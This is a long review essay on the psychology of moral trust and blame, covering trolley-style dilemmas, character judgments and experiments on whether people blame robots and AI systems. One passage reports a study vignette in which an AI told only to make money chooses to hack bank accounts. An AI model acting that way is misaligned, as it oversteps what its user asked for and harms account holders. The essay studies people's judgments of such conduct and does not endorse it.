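FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a successful one by Bostyn and Roets (2017). Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, extended the research to 23,929 people in 22 countries. They asked about leaders facing decisions in the COVID-19 pandemic, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first.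 Leaders lost trust when they endorsed harming some people for the greater good, but gained it when they wanted to send medicine wherever it was most needed, even to another country.

*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports that participants mostly trusted people who agreed with them about a moral dilemma. The study showed 930 people variations on a case in which a doctor can save several patients from a gas leak by venting the gas into a room with a soldier in it. On a five-point scale, participants who accepted the sacrifice trusted others who accepted it about 1.2 points more than they trusted those who refused. Participants who refused trusted fellow refusers about 0.8 points more. Since most participants accepted the sacrifice, people who accepted it were trusted more overall.

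This result covers only one basic dilemma, and the researchers excluded 470 other participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing. But the pattern was the same when they included everyone and when they reanalysed a pilot study that used the footbridge dilemma. Everett and colleagues may therefore have ruled out simple agreement too early. When the manager trusts a nurse for giving the right answer to a moral question, it may be partly because he agrees with her.

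### Whether the trust was deserved

None of these experiments shows that refusers are more trustworthy. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, tested this by measuring how much money refusers and people who accepted the sacrifice returned when others trusted them with it. As in the earlier research, participants sent more to refusers than to people who accepted the sacrifice (69.2 percent against 57.7 percent). But refusers gave back 33.2 percent of what they received and the others gave back 34.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recipients got 60 cents for every 20 cents a sender gave up, so senders got back about 20 cents on average from either group and roughly broke even.

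Participants also overestimated how generous refusers would be. They guessed that refusers would give a stranger 30 percent of a small sum and that the others would give 24 percent, but refusers gave 22 percent and the others 24 percent. Only 72 people returned money in the first experiment, so it could have missed a small difference, and a trust game with strangers measures only part of what makes someone a good partner. Capraro and colleagues also describe a study with hypothetical games in which refusers were no more trustworthy but did contribute more to a group project. Still, people who trusted refusers more in the trust game gained nothing by it.

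People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas may not even predict what they would do in a real one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) found that participants' answers to such dilemmas did not predict whether they would redirect an electric shock from five mice to one when they believed the choice was real.

### What acquaintances agree about

A stranger's answer to a dilemma is weak evidence of their character, and people who have known someone for years should judge that person more accurately. Testing this requires a standard to compare their opinions with, but Voiklis and Malle point out that laboratories rarely have an objective criterion for the correct moral judgment. The same problem applies to judgments of character, so psychologists often measure agreement instead. If several people who know someone independently reach the same opinion, something about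 that person probably led them to it.

In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues asked 173 students and members of the public to rate themselves on 41 statements about traits such as honesty, fairness and compassion. They also asked 493 of the participants' friends, relatives and colleagues to rate the participants on the same statements. For overall moral character, self-ratings correlated with an acquaintance's ratings at 0.36, and two acquaintances' ratings of the same person correlated at 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

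These numbers are above chance but low. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that when one acquaintance places someone in the more moral half of people, another agrees about 58 percent of the time. For honesty, the correlation was only 0.09, which means they agree about 53 percent of the time. Acquaintances agreed most about temperance, at 0.35, perhaps because it is easier to see whether a friend drinks too much than whether he lies.

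The averages also combine two groups with very different levels of agreement. Acquaintances of the members of the public agreed with each other at 0.36, but acquaintances of the students agreed at only 0.08. Both groups were fairly small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Agreement could also come from a shared mistake. Helzer and colleagues considered whether acquaintances were rating people as moral because they liked them, but controlling for liking barely changed the correlations. They also considered whether people had talked their friends into a flattering view. They argue that agreement would then have been highest for the most desirable qualities, but it was lower for those. This addresses the worry about boasting well, but it is less convincing for the nurse who wants to stay out of trouble, because he may behave well in front of everyone who rates him.

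*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports somewhat more favourable results for pairs who knew each other well. Participants tended to assume that the other person's moral character was like their own, but their judgments were still reasonably accurate once the researchers allowed for this assumption and for real similarity between the two. Accuracy was again measured against the other person's self-report.

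### Lies, and people who know the norms but don't care

Anyone who relies on people's accounts of their own conduct has to notice when they lie, and most people are bad at this. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of lie-detection experiments and found that people without special training or aids judged 54 percent of statements correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies. The ward manager would probably do no better with only the nurse's face and voice to go on, but she also has the records, and she noticed the missing entry before he said anything about it.

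People with psychopathic traits are hard to judge for a different reason, because they may answer moral questions correctly without lying. Researchers once thought that psychopaths could not tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested whether 109 prison inmates could make this distinction. They used a forced-choice format, which made it harder for the inmates to do well by giving whatever answers would make them look good. The inmates' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

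Some individual components of psychopathy did predict performance, as did intelligence, so the study doesn't show that psychopaths understand morality as well as everyone else. But it suggests that testing whether people can recognise moral wrongs would do little to identify psychopaths. Similarly, an interviewer would learn little about whether a nurse cared about his patients by asking him whether it is wrong to neglect them.

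### When outward signs are informative

Despite these results, the manager's judgment of her nurses may be fairly good. She has more to go on than one answer from a stranger, and several features of human life make an incompetent nurse less likely to satisfy her for long. Machines may or may not share these features.

People judge each other's moral competence partly by assuming that others resemble themselves. When a nurse hurries to a patient who cries out, his manager assumes that the cry affected him much as it would have affected her, and she is usually right. This method is crude, but it works fairly well because people tend to learn norms in similar ways and have similar feelings. It works badly with a psychopath, who can know the norms without having the concern that normally accompanies that knowledge.

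Long acquaintance helps because single acts are poor evidence. *Moral Character* cites 1928 research by Hartshorne and May, which found a correlation of only about 0.2 between children's honesty in one situation and their honesty in another. If that is typical, a standard statistical formula implies that a person's average honesty over 20 situations would correlate with their average over 20 others at about 0.83. More recently, Meindl and colleagues had students report on their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. The students' reported behaviour in one half of the study correlated with their reported behaviour in the other half at between 0.66 and 0.97.

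But the situations have to differ, and the manager mostly sees supervised day shifts. Reputation helps, because other people have seen the nurse in other situations. His previous employer may know how he behaved on nights, and a former colleague may know whether he let others take the blame for his mistakes. A bad reputation also has consequences. Everett and colleagues cite research showing that people choose the most cooperative partners and gradually exclude those who contribute less.

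People face sanctions for careless judgments as well as for bad conduct. Voiklis and Malle argue that the demand for evidence tends to make blame more accurate, because people challenge those who make hasty accusations. They acknowledge that members of a group may demand this fairness for each other but not for outsiders they dislike. Sanctions also make good conduct easier for the manager to predict but less informative about a nurse's motives, because nurses who neglect patients lose their jobs.

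Keeping up a pretence also requires sacrifices. A nurse who doesn't care about his patients has to give up many small advantages to look as if he does, such as an uninterrupted break or an easy lie about a late dose. He has to do this with everyone who might compare notes, for as long as he works there. A nurse who does care gives up the same things, but he gets something he wants in return. So it is plausible that most pretenders eventually slip or stop trying, and that years of good conduct involving such sacrifices are better evidence of concern than anything a person says. The refusers in Capraro and colleagues' experiment gave up nothing by saying that the stranger should live, and they kept as much of the money as everyone else.

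## Do people blame machines, and do they hold them to the same norms as humans?

If an infusion pump overdoses a patient, the ward manager takes it out of service and calls the supplier, but if a nurse makes the same mistake, she asks him how it happened, and how much she blames him depends on his answer. The manager could treat a robot nurse either way. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will blame robots once they see enough elements of moral competence in them. Psychologists have since run many experiments on whether people blame machines, and for what.

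### Arguing with a robot

Most of these experiments use written stories, but *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) used a real robot. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from the Japanese research institute ATR. The visit ended with a scavenger hunt. Robovie scored it wrongly and denied each student the $20 prize they had won. The researchers then interviewed each student for 50 minutes.

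All the students had engaged with Robovie socially, and 65 percent said it was at least partly to blame. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). These are accusations of intentional wrongdoing, which people don't seriously make against a faulty bathroom scale. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, the students placed Robovie somewhere between a person and an ordinary machine: a human who made the same mistake would have been more accountable in their eyes, and a vending machine less.

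Because the study had only 40 participants, the true share of such students who would blame Robovie could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. Time also reported that human operators were controlling Robovie from another room, so the experiment shows that people will blame something that looks like a robot and talks like a person. The robot plainly didn't deserve any blame, because the researchers had planned the error and the robot had no control over it.

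A sizeable minority of people refuse to blame machines. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 paper by Malle and Scheutz with Jodi Forlizzi and John Voiklis, reports three experiments in which people judged a decision by a human, a robot or an AI system. Depending on the experiment, 23 to 36 percent of participants refused to treat the artificial agents as targets of blame. Only 12 to 17 percent refused to judge whether the machine's action was wrong. This fits the distinction between judging an act and blaming an agent. Some people will say that a robot did the wrong thing but find it pointless to blame the robot.

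How often people refuse to blame a machine also depends on the kind of machine. In the third of these experiments, 45 percent of those who saw a picture of a stationary AI system refused to blame it, compared with 26 percent of those who saw a robot. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked about a military decision and found that 51 percent of participants denied moral agency to an autonomous drone, while 29 percent denied it to an AI. Those who denied it gave reasons such as "it's a machine" and "merely programmed". So the average blame rating for robots in an experiment often combines ratings from people who blame the robot about as much as they would a human with zeros from people who refuse on principle to blame a machine.

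### Choice and free will

Philosophers who deny that robots can be moral agents often say that robots lack free will. Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle tested whether ordinary people care about free will when they assign blame. They showed each of 197 online volunteers one of five characters: a normal human, a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot (Brown University, 2014). Participants read about seven offences by their character and rated how much blame it deserved for each. They then said whether it could choose, whether it could form intentions and whether it had a soul.

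Participants generally thought that a normal human and a human without self-control both had souls, but that only the normal one of the two had free will. They thought a cyborg had free will but no soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and a robot and the human without self-control least. Across the characters, participants tended to attribute more free will and blame to those that could choose intentionally and were free from other people's control.

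A second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four characters to cover every combination of having or lacking a soul and being able or unable to choose. Of these volunteers, 68 percent said they believed in souls, but whether a character had a soul accounted for only 7 percent of the prediction of free will judgments and none of the prediction of blame judgments. People who believe in souls apparently don't use that belief when they assign blame.

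Attempts to change people's moral judgments by weakening their general belief in free will had little or no effect. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that people judge a particular offender by whether they think that offender could choose, rather than by their general belief in free will.

This helps Malle's proposal, because a robot might display a capacity for choice, whereas nobody knows how it could display a soul. But the 2014 experiments, which he cites as evidence that people readily blame a robot that can choose, support that claim less than he suggests. The robot was among the characters participants blamed least, and the character who could choose but had no soul was a cyborg with a human brain. Participants may have credited the cyborg with feelings and consciousness as well as choice, and they might not do the same for a robot made entirely of metal and software.

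A philosopher who thinks that blame requires more than choice can also accept all of these results, because Monroe and colleagues found what people look for when they blame, which could be less than blame requires.

### An AI and its user

When an AI causes harm while carrying out a user's request, people may blame the AI more than the user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people to read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The AI did so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, on scales from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 78.4 for blame and the user 45. Participants also rated the AI higher for having caused the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and for being able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1).

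In the foreseeability ratings, participants credited the machine with more foresight than the human, even though foresight is a mental capacity. But the user had asked for something innocent, and the AI had chosen the crime. If a man asked his accountant to make him some money and the accountant robbed a bank, most people would likewise blame the accountant more and say he had a better idea of what was coming.

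Carro and Lagnado therefore varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the means. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the AI only followed the order, the ratings reversed. Participants gave the user 86.7 for blame and 81 for foreseeability, and the AI 47.4 and 51.9, although the AI still broke into the accounts. When the AI chose both the goal and the means, they blamed it about as much as when it chose only the means (73.2 against 73.7). The ratings depended mostly on who had chosen the crime, which agrees with Monroe, Dillon and Malle's finding about choice and freedom from control.

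Another experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had made the same decision or performed the same action. People are therefore harsher on whoever chose to rob the bank, and somewhat harsher still if that was a human. The AI's high ratings in the original story don't show that people are harsher on machines in general.

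Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. Participants judged the developer a major cause and, as a result, attributed less to the user but not less to the AI. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and the software that acted on its output, participants judged the software to be more of a cause. People seem to connect responsibility with acting as well as deciding, which may matter for language models that mostly advise.

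Carro and Lagnado's survey of the literature shows that other comparisons of humans and machines have had mixed results, so no single result should be taken as the way people treat machines in general. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blame self-driving systems more than the humans involved. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference between humans and AI in healthcare. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision.

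### Reluctance to let machines decide

People can blame a machine for a decision and also think it should never have made that decision. In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people generally consider robots less appropriate than humans as moral decision-makers. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports that this finding held regardless of the type of moral decision or its outcome. People may therefore still object to a robot that gets the right answer, because their objection is not mainly about the answer.

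Sundvall and colleagues suggest that the aversion may arise because people think robots have less of a mind, especially weaker emotions. Participants in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* did rate robots very low on the capacity to feel fear, pain and pleasure, and moderately on self-control, thought and memory. They also rated the human more favourably than any of the machines on a combined measure of trust, reliability, intelligence and popularity, whatever the agent decided.

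People can evidently blame someone for a hard choice and still think better of him for making it. In the first experiment, participants blamed the human more for intervening than for standing back, but found him more intelligent and trustworthy when he intervened.

This complicates the acceptance claim, because people can blame a robot without accepting it as a partner. A ward manager could blame a robot for a mistake and still refuse to let it work nights, just as she could blame a visitor for interfering with a drip without considering him for a job.

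### A runaway train in a coal mine

To find out whether people apply the same norms to machines as to humans, researchers have to put both in the same situation. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) first did this in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, which reports two online experiments with 316 participants. They moved the trolley problem to a coal mine, where a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", depending on the participant, can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner but the four will live.

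Some participants said whether the sacrifice was permissible before they learned what the agent had done. Others learned the decision and said whether it was morally wrong. Everyone then rated how much blame the agent deserved for what it had done, from 0 to 100. Malle later averaged the blame ratings across the two experiments:

| Judgment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing one to save four is permissible | 65% | 78% |
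| It was wrong to make the sacrifice | 49% | 13% |
| It was wrong not to make it | 15% | 30% |
| Blame for making the sacrifice | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| Blame for not making it | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Most participants thought the human and the robot were each permitted to sacrifice the one miner, though more thought so of the robot. Many more participants condemned the human for making the sacrifice than for refusing to, whereas more condemned the robot for refusing than for making it. Participants blamed the human 35.6 points more for acting than for doing nothing, but the robot only 8.8 points more.

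Researchers who collected only one of the three judgments would have reached quite different conclusions depending on which one they chose. Permissibility alone suggests that people mostly approve of the sacrifice and are slightly more willing to approve when a robot makes it. Wrongness alone suggests that people expect opposite things of humans and robots. Blame alone suggests that people prefer both agents to do nothing, but that this preference is much weaker for the robot.

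The robot's ratings show most clearly why researchers need to ask about wrongness and blame separately. More people thought it was wrong for the robot to do nothing than to act, yet on average the robot was blamed a little more for acting. This reversal isn't a result of averaging across experiments, because it also appears in the experiment that asked about wrongness, where the robot received 40 points of blame for acting and 29 for doing nothing. A person might think the robot was right to divert the train and still hold it responsible for the miner's death. Researchers would miss this if they asked only whether the act was wrong or permissible.

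The 2015 experiments support the view that the choice between acting and refraining affects a robot's blame less than a human's, and that a robot that does nothing receives more blame than a human who does nothing. Later papers sometimes oversimplify these results. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* says that earlier work found people blame robots more for inaction than for action, but the averages in Malle's summary show that robots received slightly more blame for action.

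### The same mine with different words and pictures

The difference between human and robot depended on how researchers told the story. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, rewrote it so that the train would slow down because it hit the single miner. His death was now the means of saving the others rather than a side effect, as in the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Among 199 participants, 36 percent thought it wrong to act and 16 percent thought it wrong not to, whether the agent was human or robot. Blame showed the same pattern, with 41.6 points for acting and 21.5 for doing nothing.

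Scheutz and Malle suggest that people may hold humans and robots to the same norm when it comes to using someone's death as a means, but the wording of their new story offers a simpler explanation. The story used the phrase "direct the train toward the single miner", and *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* later found that this phrase was enough to remove the difference in blame. The difference came back with a neutral phrase about switching the train onto the side rail. It is therefore hard to tell whether participants who read the new story were responding to the use of a man as a means or to a more vivid reminder that he was there.

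The order of the questions mattered too. Participants who read the rewritten story judged one agent and then the other in the same situation. Of those who judged the human first, 14 percent thought it wrong for him to do nothing, compared with 35 percent of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that the comparison with a passive machine makes people expect more of a person. Whatever the reason, the norm is not very firm if the order of the questions can shift judgments by 21 points.

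*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* also tested whether a robot's appearance affects blame. Participants read the mine story next to drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI system. The text was the same for both robots. In the first experiment, with 633 people, those who read the neutral phrase blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing (47.9 against 27.8), but blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing (31.4 against 24.0). Like the human, the humanoid robot received more blame for acting, by 10.3 points. Malle and Scheutz concluded that a human-like appearance leads people to judge a robot as they would a person.

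This conclusion needs more evidence than the researchers had. The mechanical robot differed reliably from the human and the humanoid robot did not, but that does not establish that the two robots differed from each other. When the researchers compared the robots directly, they found a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in nine. The stationary AI looked nothing like a person, yet participants' blame for it also followed the human pattern. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of an AI and fall back on their judgments of humans.

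The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not reproduce the result. Participants blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot, and the gap was only slightly bigger for the human (18.1 points) than for the robot (13.4). Malle and Scheutz reported this failure and ran a third experiment with 423 people. In the version without pictures, participants gave the human 53.0 points of blame for acting and 22.3 for doing nothing, and gave the robot 26.4 either way. With pictures, the mechanical robot again received slightly more blame for doing nothing than for acting. Neither result would be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, though both point the same way as the first experiment.

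Judgments of wrongness did not reliably differ between the human and the mechanical robot in any of the three experiments, although they had shown the sharpest contrast in 2015. These results suggest a real but small difference in blame that occurs under some wordings and not others. I put much less weight on the claim about the robot's appearance.

Studies by other research groups offer some support for the difference in blame. According to Sundvall and colleagues, Komatsu and colleagues (2021) found that people in both the United States and Japan judged a robot more negatively than a human specifically for failing to make the sacrifice. The expectation that a robot should step in is therefore not limited to Americans.

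### A missile strike, a nurse and a lifeguard

If people simply wanted machines to save the greatest number, the same pattern should appear in other dilemmas. *AI in the Sky* tested this with a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast area. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the strike or cancels it.

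The first study had 720 participants. More of them thought it wrong for the human pilot to cancel (26 percent) than to launch (15 percent). For the machines, more thought it wrong to launch (28 percent) than to cancel (20 percent). Blame followed the same pattern, but the effect was small. In the mine dilemma, people had judged the human more harshly than the machine for killing one person to save others, but here they judged the pilot more harshly for refusing to risk killing someone.

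Malle and colleagues then asked new participants what the agent ought to do, before revealing what it did. About 83 percent said the human should launch, 83 percent said the AI should, and 80 percent said the drone should. People can agree about what agents ought to do and still blame them differently if they accept different justifications. The researchers suggest that participants saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so his orders helped justify launching and gave him less excuse for refusing. They suggest that participants saw the machines as more independent and gave the orders less weight.

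Two changes to the story gave this explanation some support. When the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once, the gap between blame for the drone and blame for the pilot shrank enough that chance could easily explain it. When they gave the pilot full authority to decide, participants blamed him only 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points for an ordinary pilot. The second result fell just short of statistical significance, and Malle and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

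A bigger worry is how Malle and colleagues handled refusals. They excluded everyone who denied that the machine could be a moral agent, which in the first study meant half of those who read about the drone. They excluded no comparable group from the human condition, so the remaining participants who judged the drone may have differed from those who judged the pilot, for instance in their attitudes to technology or the military. Malle and colleagues reply that most of those they excluded gave the machine little or no blame whatever it did, so leaving them out should not affect the comparison between launching and cancelling. That is reasonable, but refusals sometimes depend on the agent's decision. In the second experiment of *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, more people refused to blame the agent when it had done nothing.

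Michael Laakasuo's research group in Helsinki has studied how people judge a human or robot nurse who either forcibly medicates a patient or refuses to. In a 2022 paper that Sundvall and colleagues summarise, participants judged the robot more negatively than the human for forcing the medication. When the nurse refused, they judged the robot as favourably as the human, or more so. People seem readier to let a human override a patient than to let a machine do it.

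The same group found in 2021 that people considered decisions by robots with human-like faces less moral than the same decisions by humans or by robots without such faces. This conflicts with the suggestion that people judge humanoid robots as they judge humans. Sundvall and colleagues point out that a face may affect people differently than a human-like body does, and that judging how moral a decision was differs from assigning blame. A company that gives its robot nurse a friendly face to win patients' trust can't assume that patients will approve of the robot's decisions.

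In the mine story, saving the greater number requires action and respecting the rule against killing requires inaction, so a participant who blames a robot for not making the sacrifice may simply dislike robots that do nothing. To address this flaw, Sundvall and colleagues replaced the train with a boating accident. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, everyone ends up in the water, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the pair who caused the accident. Either choice requires the lifeguard to act but not to kill anyone.

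Participants judged the robot more negatively for rescuing the two motorboaters than for rescuing the innocent fisherman, but they did not judge the human more negatively for that choice. The preference for the fisherman also appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally at fault, participants instead preferred the robot to save two people over one. Judgments of the robot and the human differed most when the lifeguard broke the norm that the story emphasized.

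These experiments (3,752 participants, not counting the web survey) make it hard to argue that people want robots to be utilitarian. Participants wanted the robot to save more lives when the victims were otherwise alike, and to favour innocent victims when only some were innocent. People apply both norms to humans too, but they allowed the robot less room to depart from them.

### Different norms, different minds or different excuses

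Some of this evidence fits the idea that people hold machines to different norms. More people permitted the robot in the mine to make the sacrifice than permitted a human to, and fewer accepted the use of force by a robot nurse than by a human one. But in the missile story people gave humans and machines the same obligations, and the lifeguard studies suggest that people apply familiar norms more strictly to machines, which would lead them to blame machines more often for breaking the same norms.

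Some of the strictness may come from what the robot is built to do. Sundvall and colleagues note that when a robot stands idle in an emergency, people may wonder why anyone gave it the task. People expect more of a lifeguard than of a passing swimmer, and they may treat a rescue robot as a lifeguard whose only purpose is rescue. This would explain why people judge a robot harshly for inaction, but not why they object when a robot nurse uses force to do its job.

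Another explanation is that people think machines have less of a mind. This probably explains why a minority refuses to blame them at all. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who perceived more mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. But if people blame robots less because they have less of a mind, they should do so whatever the robot does. In the mine, the robot received about three quarters as much blame as the human for making the sacrifice but about 1.75 times as much for not making it, so something else must have raised its blame for doing nothing.

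A likely explanation is that people excuse a human for hesitating. Most of us can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to send a train towards a man with his back turned, but few people imagine that a repair robot feels this. Komatsu and colleagues similarly argued that human inaction is easier to understand than robot inaction, and Malle and Scheutz suggest that people may see a mechanical robot as more rational and less affected by guilt or concern for its reputation. If so, people would be less likely to excuse a robot than a human for holding back, and would blame it somewhat less for acting, because they assume it lacks these feelings.

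Differences in justification can explain the results for both the mine and the missile strike, which a simple preference for utilitarian machines cannot. People excuse the repairman because killing is hard and the pilot because he had orders. But someone who looks for an excuse after seeing the results will usually find one. A fairer test would ask one group which excuses they accept from a human and from a robot, then use their answers to predict how much another group blames each. The missile study came closest to this by varying the pilot's authority and measuring the effect, but nobody yet knows how widely its explanation applies.

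Suppose a human nurse and a robot nurse must each decide whether to give a suffering patient more morphine without a doctor's approval. If people applied different norms to the two, they would say that the nurses should act differently. If people differ only in the excuses they accept, they may say that both nurses should wait for the doctor, but be more forgiving of the human if he gave in, because they know how hard it is to listen to someone in pain.

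### What the stories leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read a few paragraphs online and marked their judgments on a slider. They had no connection to the miner, the robot or its maker, and their answers had no consequences. In Bostyn and colleagues' experiment with mice, hypothetical answers predicted real choices poorly. Blame for an imaginary robot could be an equally poor predictor of what a patient's family would say about a real one.

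The stories also limit whom participants can blame. The mine story includes a robot and some miners, but no manufacturer, manager or safety inspector. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer, participants treated the developer as a major cause, without treating the AI as less of one. After a real accident, people would also have to find out who knew what, and jurors would have to divide the fault among parties represented by lawyers. The students in Kahn and colleagues' study saw the robot in person, but even they did not know who was operating it.

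Most importantly, the stories describe a robot that "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, whereas an observer would normally have to look for evidence of these capacities. A participant who accepts this description has accepted that the robot can understand a situation and choose, which is most of what Monroe and colleagues found people require for blame. The mine stories do not mention whether the robot can learn from criticism, which is Malle's own condition for blaming it.

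So the words "advanced" and "state-of-the-art", which a manufacturer could apply to any robot, were enough for two thirds of participants to blame the repair robot. They had not seen it show that it knew the norms of the mine, explain its decision or apologise to the miner's family.

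## What convinces people that a machine is morally competent?

In 2015, Malle and Scheutz predicted that people would treat a robot as a moral agent once they perceived enough of the five elements in it, but they gave two different thresholds. In the abstract, the robot needs norms, vocabulary and at least one of the three activities, while in the body of the paper it needs only norms and any one of the other four elements.

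The two versions differ over robots that don't talk. Suppose a delivery robot on a hospital ward gives way to stretchers and waits outside while a nurse washes a patient. It appears to know some norms and act on them, which is enough for the lower threshold. It doesn't meet the higher one because it has shown no moral vocabulary. To find out which threshold is right, researchers would have to show people robots with different combinations of the elements and see which robots people blame or hold to obligations. Researchers have mostly varied other things, such as how intelligent a machine is, how it words its answers and what it says after a mistake.

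Familiarity may also affect whether people treat a robot as a social partner. Malle and Scheutz cite a study in which toddlers at a childcare centre at first treated a robot very differently from other children, but after a few months treated it as a peer. The toddlers probably did so without assessing whether the robot had a system of norms.

A robot could also have an element of moral competence and get no credit for it. Malle and Scheutz expect people to see robots as low in status, and people don't always let those of low status criticise them. If a robot nurse correctly tells a consultant that he has the wrong dose, he may find it insolent, even though a competent colleague should do the same.

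### Inferring morality from intelligence

People who learn that a machine is highly intelligent also expect it to be more moral. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), using nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. They had to assume that experts had correctly rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high or very low. Participants rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral, whether human or AI.

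People who rate an agent as highly "moral" could mean that it knows right from wrong or that it cares about the difference, so Myers and Everett asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately in their last three studies. For competence, they asked how much the agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict the good and bad outcomes of its actions, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they asked how concerned it is with avoiding harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is. Their notion of competence is narrower than Malle and Scheutz's, which includes deciding and acting well. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

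In the first of the three studies, participants rated the more intelligent agents higher on both competence and motivation, though the effect on competence was much larger. In the second, 362 participants rated either a human, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI, twice, first with very low intelligence and then after a pill or a breakthrough in machine learning had raised it to a superhuman level. On seven-point scales, competence ratings rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI, while motivation ratings rose by about 0.8 and 1.75. In the third study, participants were asked directly how much the increase in intelligence would change each trait. They expected both traits to increase about as much for the human as for the AI.

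Participants inferred moral motivation from intelligence in all three studies, but the rise was larger for the AI than for the human in only one. Myers and Everett suggest that people see human morality as intuitive and think a machine would have to work it out by reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the AI had more room to improve, since participants in the first study thought humans had more moral motivation overall. A pill also leaves Tom's upbringing and friendships unchanged, whereas a breakthrough in machine learning might change almost everything about an AI.

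It is fairly reasonable to infer moral competence from intelligence, at least in Myers and Everett's narrow sense of competence. A machine has to learn a ward's norms, predict the effects of a wrong dose and explain a refusal, and a more intelligent machine will usually do these things better. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions.

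Inferring moral motivation from intelligence is much riskier. An intelligent fraudster may understand what his victims would object to and use that understanding to hide it from them. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't tell from a machine's intelligence whether it cares about anyone. Myers and Everett argue that more capable models currently behave better largely because companies train them extensively to be safe. People may therefore be roughly right about today's systems for the wrong reason, and would misjudge a more capable model released without that training.

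People who trust a machine to care about morality because it understands morality are relying on a disputed theory. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some modern philosophers argue that anyone who really grasps a moral reason is moved by it. On their view, the orthogonality thesis is wrong, and a machine intelligent enough to understand morality would also care about it. But the evidence that psychopaths can recognise moral wrongs without caring about them makes this theory harder to believe.

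The motivation ratings may also overstate how much caring people attribute to machines. The fairness question mentioned being "unbiased and impartial", and people might call a machine impartial because they think it has no feelings about anyone. Myers and Everett averaged the three motivation questions in their main analysis, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the fairness question.

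People may also misjudge how intelligent a machine is. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations if it seems intelligent, and that its voice can affect how intelligent it seems. A hospital could therefore make a robot's advice about morphine seem wiser by changing the robot's voice.

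### Performance trust and moral trust

When Myers and Everett raised the intelligence of Tom and OmegaAI, trust in the AI rose by about two points on a seven-point scale, while trust in Tom hardly changed. This result is hard to interpret because they measured trust with a single question about how trustworthy the agent would be, which doesn't distinguish between different kinds of trust. A ward manager, for example, may trust an infusion pump to deliver the right dose and trust a nurse not to hide an overdose.

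Researchers increasingly measure trust in a machine's performance separately from trust in its morality. In 2021 work that Myers and Everett draw on, Malle and Ullman group the dimensions of trust into performance trust, which concerns whether a machine is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Claessens and Everett found in a 2026 study of AI in general and of 20 specific systems that people's views on both predicted their overall trust.

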